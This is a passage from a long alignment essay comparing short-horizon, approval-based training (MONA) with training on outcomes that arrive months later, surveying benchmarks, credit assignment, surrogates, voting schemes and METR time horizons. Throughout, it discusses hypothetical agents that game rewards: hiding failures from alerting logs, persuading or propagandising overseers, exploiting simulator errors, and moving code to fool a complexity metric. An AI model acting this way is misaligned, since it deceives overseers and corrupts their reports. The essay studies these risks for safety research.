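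Ngo went further and argued that good approval might be open to manipulation even without observed results. Suppose an agent is building a rocket. To reward it for making the right nuts and bolts, the overseer has to know months ahead which ones the rocket will need. If she can predict the agent's work in that much detail, she can probably also predict a persuasive message it plans to write, and imagining it may persuade her. Filan asked Lindner about a similar example of Ngo's, in which an AI writes a book containing propaganda. Lindner agreed that such a strategy could earn the highest approval, but thought training was much less likely to find it, because the early steps would have to look good for other reasons.

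Much of Shah's case rested on an overseer more capable than the agent, such as a person helped by many copies of it, or the judge of a debate between two agents. Such an overseer could train an agent that does better than any unaided person. Shah accepted that someone training an agent more intelligent than herself would probably have to focus on consequences. He and Ngo agreed that their main difference was whether people can give useful approval without focusing on them. Shah thought they could, because people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb. For example, an engineer can reject untested code without estimating how many outages it would cause next month. Such habits are good guides to familiar work, but they are less likely to help her recognise an unfamiliar plan that would halve her costs.

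Approval also has a performance advantage. In ordinary training, the agent has to work out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result, a problem called credit assignment. With approval, the overseer has already done this by scoring each action. Ngo said he would consider short-horizon training more competitive if long-term credit assignment turned out to be a major bottleneck. Lindner reported that in some experiments MONA made good opening steps easier to discover, after which the agent explored from better positions and needed less data. But good approval scores are expensive to collect, and he accepted that they might well cost more than MONA saves in computation. Collecting late outcomes also costs money, so this doesn't settle which method is cheaper.

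### How well people and models judge plans

Lindner's hope for a superhuman research assistant depends on overseers recognising good research proposals. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE*, using AI safety proposals written by a language model. Researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time. Afterwards, they agreed 68% of the time on judgments they felt strongly confident about.

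For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice only 77% of the time, even though the first group of experts was confident and saw a large difference. The improvement after discussion is encouraging for MONA, which lets overseers consult each other before they score a step.

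Language models did worse. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, plus or minus about ten percentage points, and nearly all the models' scores were statistically compatible with guessing. Fable 5's agreement rose to 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. A developer who had a model supply the approval to save money would therefore have taken a considerable risk in this kind of work.

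More effort might improve these results. One commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and noted that Fable 5 reasoned in very little text and couldn't search the web. An overseer with a month to decide should do better.

A judge can also fail by approving too much. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. With standard instructions, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, approved every proposal that experts considered sound but rejected only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With stricter instructions, it rejected 55.6% of the unsound proposals but approved only 74.4% of the sound ones. An agent trained with the lenient judge would have had almost no reason to avoid unsound work, while the strict judge would have discouraged about a quarter of the sound proposals.

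Agreement with experts still doesn't show whether anyone can predict results, because the experts may all be wrong about a project that nobody has carried out. *TastyBench* comes closer to testing prediction, because it asks models how quickly papers will gain citations. Leading models were quite bad at it. The paper suggests that citations may be a poor measure of a project's value, so a model with good judgment might also have scored badly. A company with thousands of finished projects could run a better test by asking its overseers to score the original plans and comparing their scores with the results.

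## What it costs to train on outcomes that take months to arrive

If a company's overseers turn out to be poor judges of plans, it could train its agent on real results instead. It would have to wait for those results, separate the agent's contribution from luck, and work out which of the agent's many decisions made the difference. Money can make the last two tasks easier, but it can do very little to shorten the wait.

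### Waiting

Training improves an agent through a long series of updates, each starting from the agent that the previous one produced. If a run needs 1,000 updates in a row, waiting an hour for feedback before each one adds about 42 days, and waiting six months adds 500 years.

Running many episodes in parallel gives each update more data, but the data doesn't arrive any sooner. With 10,000 copies of the maintenance agent working on 10,000 products, the company would still wait six months for its first six-month results, and all of them would be about the same version of the agent. The AI Futures Project essay *Beyond The Last Horizon* gives the hypothetical example of training an AI on a billion video games that take ten hours each, ten billion hours in all. A million copies playing at once would finish in about 14 months, but each copy would have to play for ten hours before it could learn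 from the end of a game.

The company could instead start a new batch of episodes every day. After the first six months, results would arrive daily, and 1,000 updates would take a little over three years. But each batch would come from a version of the agent that was about 180 updates old. Researchers call this off-policy learning, which means learning from the actions of a different policy, such as an older version of the agent.

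The standard correction weights each old record by how much more or less likely the current agent is than the old one to take the same actions. Over a long episode, these weights become extreme. If the current agent is 5% more likely to take each of 100 recorded actions, the record counts about 131 times as much as it did originally, and if it is 5% less likely, the record counts 0.6% as much. A few records can then dominate the update. No correction can supply results for something the old agent never tried, so a plan the agent first thinks of today gets its first real score in six months.

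### Noise

Over six months, a product's costs also depend on how many customers it gains, what its suppliers charge and whether a key engineer leaves. Suppose the maintenance agent makes a change that saves money once, by an amount equal to 0.2 standard deviations of the normal weekly variation in costs. (The World Bank's development blog gives the same figure as a typical finding for the effect of education programmes on test scores.) To detect the saving, the company could compare products that got the change with products that didn't. The number it needs in each group is about

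n ≈ 15.7 × T / d²

Here d is the effect size in weekly standard deviations and T is the number of weeks counted. The 15.7 is based on an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. For a single week, n is about 400. If the noise is independent from week to week, the total over 26 weeks has 26 times the variance of one week, and the company needs about 10,400 products in each group to detect the same saving.

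The result is very different if the saving repeats every week:

| Weeks counted | Products per group, one-off saving | Products per group, saving repeats weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 100 |
| 13 | 5,200 | 31 |
| 26 | 10,400 | 15 |

A repeated saving grows in proportion to the number of weeks, while the standard deviation of the noise grows only with its square root. A company with few products therefore gains a lot by waiting, but one with 400 products in each group could have seen the saving in the first week.

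A company has to wait when the benefit only begins after months, as with the reorganised product that made later features cheaper to build. If the company knows when the benefit should appear, it can ignore data from the early weeks and avoid most of the noise, but it can't get the result sooner.

### Crediting the right decision

The agent's own decisions also add noise. If it makes 100 changes in six months and costs fall, training has to spread the credit over all 100, including the ones that did harm.

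Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measured this effect on a toy problem. A small network labelled handwritten digits and earned 1 for each correct label. One answer had no influence on the next digit, so the ideal horizon was a single step. The researchers then made the algorithm credit each answer with the rewards for later answers too, over horizons of up to 256 steps. They predicted that the variance of the updates would be approximately

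Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

where h is the horizon, Σ is the noise that comes with the task and Π is the noise from crediting the wrong answers. When h is 1, the bracket is zero. For large h, it grows almost in step with h.

The data needed to reach 99% accuracy grew roughly linearly with the horizon from a fixed minimum, as predicted, though the fit was worse for short horizons and larger networks. Doubling the horizon may therefore add little data when the horizon is short, but it eventually doubles the data needed as the horizon gets longer. The company can collect the extra data in parallel, because a larger batch makes up for noisier updates. Real tasks are harder than the digit task because an agent's early decisions affect the situations it meets later, and it may have to explore for a long time before it earns any reward.

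This result supports part of an influential 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy. Her "effective horizon length" is the amount of data a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change to the model improves or worsens its performance. It depends on how long an action's consequences take to appear, how rare and noisy the rewards are, and whether some rare situations matter a great deal. In her forecast, the data needed for training grows in proportion to this length, so going from an effective horizon of an hour to one of a year would multiply the data by 8,760.

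Developers have made some gains on long tasks without all the compute that training directly on late outcomes would require. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her forecast earlier partly because she thought short-horizon training might be enough. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of her original forecast, found that the choice of horizon had mattered much less than her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Her measure still describes the compute needed to train directly on late outcomes, but it can't predict when AI will manage long tasks if the necessary skills carry over from short ones.

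Recent work on language-model agents has concentrated on credit assignment. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveyed 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026. A model answers a hard math competition problem in one response of 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more, while a software repair can take 20 to 100 rounds of action and reply, and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Some common training methods give every token in an attempt equal credit. If the repair fails because of a wrong command in the third round, dozens of correct commands after it get the same penalty. In one set of experiments, agents trained this way settled into repeating the same safe actions.

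The obvious remedy is to go back to a decision, try something else and compare the results. A model can do this with a mathematical argument, because it can resume from any line, but an agent that has sent an email or changed a live database can't easily go back. Zhang proves with a small example that written records may not be enough either. Suppose the maintenance agent postpones an update exactly when a supplier's servers are unstable, the log doesn't record their condition, and every week turns out fine. More logs of the same kind wouldn't show whether postponing prevented failures, made no difference or added to the risk.

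Several methods make this training more efficient. AgentPRM trains a second model to estimate how promising each step is, and needed an eighth of the data required by a method that reruns the environment from each step. CARL concentrates on decisions where the agent was uncertain, and matched ordinary training with 72% fewer updates. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for the whole episode with credit for single steps, and had the highest average success rates among the methods it compared. Its two test environments typically take only 5 to 20 rounds, though, so its results are weak evidence about work that takes months. Zhang also warns against comparing such results across papers.

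Better credit assignment would make training on long feedback horizons cheaper, but not safer. In the earlier example, the maintenance agent's change to the alerting code did cause three weeks of clean logs. An algorithm that is good at finding the step that decided the outcome would reinforce that change more strongly than ordinary training does.

### When data is scarce

An agent that trains or plans over a shorter horizon can also perform better. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied agents that estimate how their world works from limited data and then plan ahead to choose a policy. They scored every policy with a discount factor of 0.99 but let the agents plan with a smaller one, and so over a shorter horizon. In random worlds with ten states and two actions, performance first improved as the planning horizon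 grew and then got worse. The best horizon was longer when the agents had more data.

One explanation for this is overfitting. If an agent cares only about the immediate reward, and no two actions tie, only one policy can be best, whatever the agent believes about the future. With a long enough horizon, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies in these small worlds could be best, depending on how the world works. With more candidates, one is more likely to look best by luck.

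Jiang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much performance the agent loses. The part of that limit that comes from limited data grows with 1/(1 − γ)² and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. Moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that part by at least 100, so the agent needs at least 10,000 times as much data to get the same guarantee. The limit describes the worst case, and a pretrained language model starts with far more knowledge than these agents had. Still, even a company that doesn't care about safety has a good reason to ignore late results if it has only a few hundred of them, while a rival with millions has less reason to.

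The same pattern may apply within a single training run. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) argues that the number of rounds a language-model agent gets should depend on its competence rather than being fixed at the maximum from the start.

### Early measurements in place of late ones

Economists often need to know what a programme does to people's lifetime earnings, long before those lifetimes are over. A surrogate measure is an early measurement that predicts the late outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several of them. They first use data in which both early and late outcomes are known to fit a prediction Ŷ(S) of the late outcome from the early measurements S. The estimated long-run effect of a programme is then

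average Ŷ(S) for participants − average Ŷ(S) for everyone else

In a job-training experiment in California, an index based on employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years. Its standard errors were 35% smaller than those from the actual nine-year results, and matching that precision with the nine-year results would have taken about 2.4 times as many participants. The index can be more precise than the outcome it predicts because it leaves out chance variation in the later years.

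The method assumes that the programme affects the late outcome only through the early measurements. A qualification that helps people get promoted after five years, but makes no difference in the first six quarters, would break this assumption. The method also assumes that the link between early and late outcomes stays the same, which is doubtful when an AI changes how a business works.

Such an index is less reliable for training an agent than for evaluating a programme. Nobody designed the California programme to fool a statistical model, but training rewards any change that raises the index, even one that improves only the early measurements. For example, the maintenance agent could score well on a complexity measure by moving complicated code into files the measure doesn't cover.

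The feedback horizon stays short if the index uses only the first week's measurements and the company never revises old rewards. The agent then gains nothing from a trick that takes effect in month six. If the company refits the index whenever late results come in, it gradually lengthens the horizon, much as Christiano's repairs do.

Spotify has gone further and used late outcomes in a live product. It wants to recommend podcasts that people will still be listening to over the next 60 days, but a new show has no 60-day record. Adding listeners doesn't solve this, because nobody has a full result before day 60. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that forecasts each show's 60-day result and updates the forecast every day as people listen or stop listening. The system also tracks how uncertain each forecast is. To choose a recommendation, it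 randomly draws a plausible value for each show and picks the show with the highest one, so shows with uncertain forecasts have a chance to be recommended and the system can learn how they perform.

In a large live trial, the system did much better with this gradual feedback than without it, and Spotify now uses the method in a service with hundreds of millions of users. The method needs complete records of older shows to learn how the first few days usually relate to the final result. Zhang and colleagues prove that its advantage depends on how well the early signals predict that result, so if they don't predict it at all, the system has to wait for the result itself.

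The 60-day result still counts toward the recommendation, so the feedback horizon is 60 days. A horizon that long is fairly harmless here because each recommendation is a single choice from a list, not a step in a plan for that listener. An agent that took hundreds of actions over those 60 days could learn to act early in ways that raise later engagement, and the daily forecasts would reward it as soon as those actions began to work.

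### Simulators

A simulator such as Vending-Bench 2 can run through a year in an afternoon, but a simulator of a real business will make mistakes. If it gets the important things right on 99% of days and its errors are independent, it has only a 16% chance of getting through 180 days without an important mistake. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) tries to limit the damage by estimating how quickly a learned simulator's errors build up in each situation, and planning further ahead only where they build up slowly. This made training more efficient than relying on the simulator everywhere or not using one. The method can't help with a customer reaction that the simulator leaves out entirely.

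A simulator removes the wait, but the agent can still learn the alerting trick if the simulator includes the alerts and the reward at the end of the simulated year counts toward actions at its start. The agent can also learn to exploit mistakes in the simulator, which would earn it a high score but be useless in a real company. Even if the simulated year takes only an hour to run, the reward still passes back over thousands of steps.

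### Past records

Somebody has already done the waiting for events that are over. *FutureWorld* (2026), a paper about training agents to forecast, describes 2025 work by Turtel and colleagues, who trained a fairly small language model on more than 110,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model gave a probability p for each event, and its reward was

−(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 0.8 earns −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it doesn't. The model became substantially more accurate. It worked only from information that others had collected beforehand, so it didn't learn to look for evidence itself. *FutureWorld* trains agents that do their own searches, on a continuing stream of live questions, but then each reward has to wait until the question resolves.

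Training on forecasting questions whose outcomes are already known looks like the best option for a developer who wants a model to have long-range knowledge without long-range incentives. Each forecast is one step, and the model can't influence an election that is already over. The developer does have to check that the result wasn't in the model's earlier training data. A forecaster trained this way could help an engineer judge the maintenance agent's proposals, though it might favor proposals that rely on tricks, as a prediction market might.

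Records of decisions are harder to use than records of events. A company's files show what happened after the decisions its staff made, but not what would have happened under a plan nobody tried. Even when the records cover everything, current methods have trouble with long chains of decisions. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested four standard methods on up to a billion recorded steps from simulated robots, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None of the methods could do all four tasks, and all of them failed completely at the hardest, moving eight cubes. A network 35 times larger didn't solve the problem.

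Many of these methods estimate how good a situation is from their own estimate for the next situation, so errors build up from step to step. Park and colleagues tested this with a simulated lock that opens only after a series of up to 4,096 correct choices. As the series got longer, a method that passed value back one step at a time got worse much sooner than one that passed it back 64 steps at a time. Similar changes greatly improved performance on the robot tasks.

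They call this "horizon reduction", but it doesn't shorten the feedback horizon. The reward for opening the lock still reaches the first choice, but it passes through fewer estimates. An agent trained this way on old company files would have the usual incentives of outcome training, and could learn from tricks that worked for the staff.

Actually shortening the horizon can discard information that training needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if training looks only at record segments of a fixed length, the best policy can become indistinguishable from a worse one, even with unlimited data and no randomness. If the company cuts its files into one-month pieces, no piece contains both the decision to restructure the product and the savings a year later. Someone has to supply that connection, either through a surrogate measure or through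 an overseer's approval.

### Slow trials and cancer drugs

Drug companies also choose between quick and slow feedback, and economists have measured how they respond. The companies have to show in clinical trials that their treatments work. Trials for late-stage cancer are shorter than trials for early-stage cancer or prevention, because patients with advanced disease usually die sooner and a difference in survival shows up earlier. In *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams found several kinds of evidence that private investment favors shorter projects. The value of the life-years at stake appears to be large. Williams described the pattern as "more investment in drugs that take a short time to complete" (Manufacturing Chemist, *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds*).

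Budish and colleagues suggest two causes. One is short-termism, in which companies give too little weight to distant profits. The other is that patents last for a fixed time, which would affect even a perfectly patient company. If a company files a 20-year patent just before a trial begins, it has 17 years left to sell the drug without competition after a three-year trial, but only eight after a 12-year trial.

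AI developers don't face quite the same time limit, but their models go out of date. An agent trained on results that take two years to arrive has to compete with agents built on newer models, and their advantage could cancel out the benefit of what it learned. The cancer evidence is therefore an objection to the idea that competition always rewards whoever optimises for the longest run. It is still only an analogy, because the drug companies were choosing which projects to fund, not how to train a model. Their short horizons also harmed patients, who lost treatments that would have been worth the wait.

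One remedy Budish and colleagues examine is letting trials use surrogate measures instead of survival. Companies would get an answer sooner, which would make long projects more attractive even if the companies were no more patient. AI developers will probably look for similar shortcuts.

### Which way cost pulls

The time and money that slow feedback takes are enough to push developers toward feedback that arrives within hours. They can pay for more episodes to deal with noise, and credit assignment is improving, but no one can run 1,000 consecutive rounds of six-month feedback, which would take 500 years. Where late results matter, using them to build a better forecaster, surrogate or simulator takes less time and money than waiting for them before every update.

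The incentive to train on short-term feedback is weakest for companies that have very many customers and make decisions that are easy to compare. Spotify found it worthwhile to use 60-day outcomes, and a firm that maintains software for thousands of businesses might find the same.

But the savings come from shortening the wait, while the safety argument is mainly about the number of steps. An agent can take a hundred actions to repair software, or run a business for a simulated year, and still get its final score the same day. In those cases, a developer has much less reason to save money by stopping the score from counting toward the first action. Hiding failures from a log also takes only a few steps, so training could reward it even over a short horizon.

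## How well long tasks can be built from short ones

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Building a month's work out of short, separately judged steps requires a higher success rate than that. The simplest way to raise it is to attempt every step three times and take the majority answer. If the attempts are independent, two or more will fail on a given step only about three times in 10,000, and the chance of getting through all 100 steps rises to about 97%.

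Most of that improvement depends on the copies making their mistakes independently. Suppose half of the agent's mistakes come from steps that every copy gets wrong in the same way, perhaps because they all learned the same false fact about a supplier's software. Voting can't fix those steps, so the chance of a perfect run is only about 60%. If all the mistakes are like this, the chance falls back to 37%, although the company has paid for three times the work. Voting can even lower accuracy. If only 40% of attempts get a step right and the wrong attempts all agree, a majority of three is right 35% of the time.

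Voting also requires answers that can be compared, so it can replace judgment only on steps with one right answer. It is easy to check whether two copies got the same total for an invoice, but two copies planning a database migration will write different plans, and both may be good. The company then needs a test or an overseer to choose between them.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests how long a task language models can complete with voting. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models that try to write out the whole solution in one go usually manage five or six disks and almost always fail with more.

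The researchers' system, MAKER, gives each move to a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The model receives the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which the system passes on to the next call. For every move, the system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of all the others. If a single attempt is right with probability p, and the wrong attempts all agree on one alternative, the winning answer is right with probability

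1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 0.99, a lead of three votes leaves about one error in a million moves, or a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle perfectly. A lead of four raises that chance to about 99%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks don't become prohibitively expensive. GPT-4.1 mini usually made about one error per thousand moves, so a lead of three was enough, and MAKER solved the puzzle without a mistake.

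The method works because each piece of the task is tiny. The researchers calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves in each call, because copies of the model seldom produce exactly the same correct sequence when the sequence is long.

The errors were not perfectly independent. Although the model never failed both times on the same position when the researchers tested 10,000 sampled positions twice, a few positions in the full run were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduced this problem by throwing away any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since the model tended to produce both when its reasoning had gone wrong.

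MAKER is good evidence that an agent doesn't need long-horizon training to carry out a very long plan. The model only has to be good at one move, and nobody trained it on the result of the million moves. But the researchers supplied the strategy, so they tested how well the system carries out a plan, not whether it can make one. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way. In an early follow-up, agents also chose how to divide the work, and the results on multiplying large numbers were promising.

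The puzzle also makes it unusually easy to hand work over, because the position of the disks contains everything the next agent needs to know. In a software project, the code shows what earlier engineers did but often not why, so an agent that starts fresh may undo something important.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

If every step succeeds with the same probability p, an agent can complete a task of about

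H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps half of the time. At 99% reliability, H is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that small gains on short tasks can produce huge gains on long ones. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show up on an ordinary test, makes the agent's longest task ten times longer.

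Their experiments show that p doesn't stay constant in real models. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs.

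To find out why, the researchers edited the history of earlier turns so that it contained more or fewer wrong answers. The more wrong answers it contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Larger models handled a long history better, but wrong answers in it still made them less accurate. Deleting old turns helped, as did using reinforcement learning to train models to reason before they answer. Models trained this way stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

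This favours splitting up the work, at least for models that don't reason first. An agent that sees only the current state can't copy the errors of the agents before it, which may be one reason why MAKER's error rate stayed about the same however many disks there were. But each new agent also loses whatever was useful in the history.

Reasoning models can also complete long tasks without anyone splitting them into steps. In another test, a model received many words at once and had to give the correct total at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models that answered without reasoning failed beyond about six. Taking a majority vote among complete answers only slightly increased the number of words a model could handle. This is consistent with MAKER's arithmetic, in which voting helps when it happens at every small step.

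### Practice on single problems

A developer with a short feedback horizon would like skills trained on short tasks to carry over to long ones. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, tested a version of this with a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct. They chained school mathematics problems together so that the answer to one became a number in the next. For example, a babysitter's pay for one evening, multiplied by ten, became the price of a wallet in the second problem, and the amount the buyer still needed became the length of a letter in the third.

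The starting model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent it should have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1%. The researchers concluded that long chains require extra skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results, which single problems don't exercise. They then compared several ways of training, using the same amount of computation for the two alternatives to gradual lengthening shown here:

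| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 4 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Chains of one, then two, up to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Training on single problems made the model better at those but barely helped it with long chains. Starting with the longest chains didn't work either, because the model rarely reached the right final answer and so had little to learn from. Lengthening the chains gradually worked much better. The final model's score on AIME 2024, a hard math competition, also rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, though it had trained only on chained school problems.

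h1 used short problems only as material for longer chains, though people sometimes take its result as evidence that short training is enough for long tasks. The model received a reward when its last answer was right, and training credited that reward to everything it had written. A reward for the fifth answer could therefore reinforce how the model handled the first. Each chain takes very little time and counts as a single response, so the horizon is short in clock time, even though the reward applies to every step.

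The theory in *h1* doesn't settle whether a strict limit would work either. Motwani and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the data needed to train directly on chains of length H grows exponentially with H. Gradually lengthening the chains avoids this, and so does rewarding each step separately. But in the proof about separate rewards, each step still gets credit for the rewards of all later steps.

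A developer could instead reward each answer in the chain only for its own correctness. That might teach much of the missing skill, because the third answer can be right only if the model has carried the second one forward correctly. But this reward wouldn't encourage the model to write down the second answer in a form that makes the third easier, which is the same weakness that Lindner expected in the loan experiment if the applications were longer. The experiment would be easy to run, since the problems are short and have known answers.

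The *h1* results come from small models, and even the best-trained one solved fewer than 10% of the five-problem chains. A larger model may already have learned from other training to keep track of intermediate results. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an agent that excels at one-hour tasks will be good at completing a hundred of them in sequence.

### Dividing work among several agents

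Splitting a task among agents that can't see each other's work has drawbacks of its own. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They gave both the same tools and total computing budget, and tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
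|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | At least 55% |
| Software repairs | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Teams did best in financial analysis because its parts can be done separately. One agent could read regulatory news while another studied company filings and a third looked at operations. A coordinator combined their findings. A single agent with the same budget searched the sources one after another and covered none of them in depth.

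The steps in each Minecraft task have to be done in order. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks on the crafting grid and made the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and messages about them used up the budget the agents needed for thinking. All four kinds of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

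On software repairs, the teams did slightly worse than a single agent, but this result is weak evidence by itself because each combination attempted only 20 repairs. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks. If that holds for newer models, teams will become less useful as single agents improve.

These results count less against short feedback horizons than against factored cognition, where each worker sees only a small piece of the task. The Minecraft teams failed because they divided one agent's job among several. MONA keeps a single agent, which remembers everything it has done, so nobody has to split the wall into separate jobs.

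The study also didn't test the kind of voting that MAKER uses. In its least coordinated team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. MAKER generated at least three answers for every move, whereas the teams in this study had to share one agent's computation budget. A company that can pay for more computation than that might get better results from a team.

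Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Large teams of AI agents seem to run into similar problems. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how much text teams of agents used to build applications. The amount per agent was lowest at about eight agents and rose beyond that, so a team of 16 used more than twice as much in total as a team of eight. These figures don't measure how good the applications were, but they suggest that a developer can't keep reducing the text used per agent by dividing a project among more agents.

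### Arguments that look sound at every step

Even if a task divides neatly, the parts can all look right while the whole is wrong. Suppose the maintenance agent proposes moving a company's records to a new database and claims that nothing will be lost. It supports this with 1,000 smaller claims, each about one type of record, and one of them is false. An engineer who checks 50 claims at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

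She could ask other copies of the agent to check all 1,000. But if the false claim depends on a mistake that they all make, they will approve it too. A debate between two agents may not help either, because the opponent may suspect the conclusion is wrong without being able to point to the bad step. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, while studying debate as a way for people to supervise AI.

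Knowing about the problem doesn't tell the engineer whether to accept the argument. If she is 99.9% sure of each of its 1,000 claims, and the claims are independent, she should be only 37% sure that all of them are true. But an honest argument for a safe migration could look exactly the same. If she rejects every argument this long, she loses good plans that have no shorter justification. If she accepts them all, she rewards the agent for building long arguments around a flaw that nobody can find.

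MAKER avoids the problem because a known procedure gives the right answer for every move, and no agent gains from giving a wrong one. The engineer can also avoid it by running the migration on a copy of the database and counting the records afterwards. Because a quick test of the whole task makes up for weak checks of its parts, obfuscated arguments are most dangerous when no such test exists, as with a plan whose results take two years to arrive.

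### Tasks of up to 27 hours

The organisation METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time. This is different from a feedback horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

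The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their exact length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anything from 12 to 62 hours. Equal multiples of task length also aren't equally hard for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

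This growth fits the view that short training can produce long-range competence. Suppose a task consists of independent one-minute steps. A model with a one-hour horizon gets about 98.8% of its steps right, and one with a 27-hour horizon gets about 99.96%. Under this simple assumption, about one more percentage point of reliability on one-minute steps would explain the whole increase, and nobody would have needed to train on anything longer.

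It fits the opposite view equally well. Developers may have trained their models on longer and longer tasks with a score at the end, as *h1* did with mathematics problems, and the models may have learned to manage long tasks that way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing budgets, which implies that the rapid expansion of such training caused much of the recent speed-up. But the amount of reinforcement learning doesn't show how far back developers passed the rewards, because the same budget could have paid for a thousand short exercises or a single long one.

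To tell the two explanations apart, a developer would have to train two copies of one model on the same tasks with the same amount of computation. One copy would get a score after each step, and that score would count for that step only. The other would get a score at the end that counted for every step. If the two copies' time horizons were about equal, the short feedback horizon would have done little to reduce the model's capability on this kind of work.

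METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes real projects hard. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR also asked models to design new tests for AI systems and to score philosophical arguments. Its staff judged none of the test designs useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the chart-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap may come from how he extrapolated the chart, but it is large enough that 27 hours is a poor guide to how long an agent can work on a messy project without help.

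### Many steps and late answers

A task can be long because it has many steps, or because it takes months or years to find out whether the work was any good.

| | The result arrives when the work ends | The result arrives months or years later |
|---|---|---|
| Few steps | A small bug fix with good tests | Setting the price of a new product |
| Many steps | The 20-disk puzzle, or a 27-hour coding task | Restructuring software so that future features cost less |

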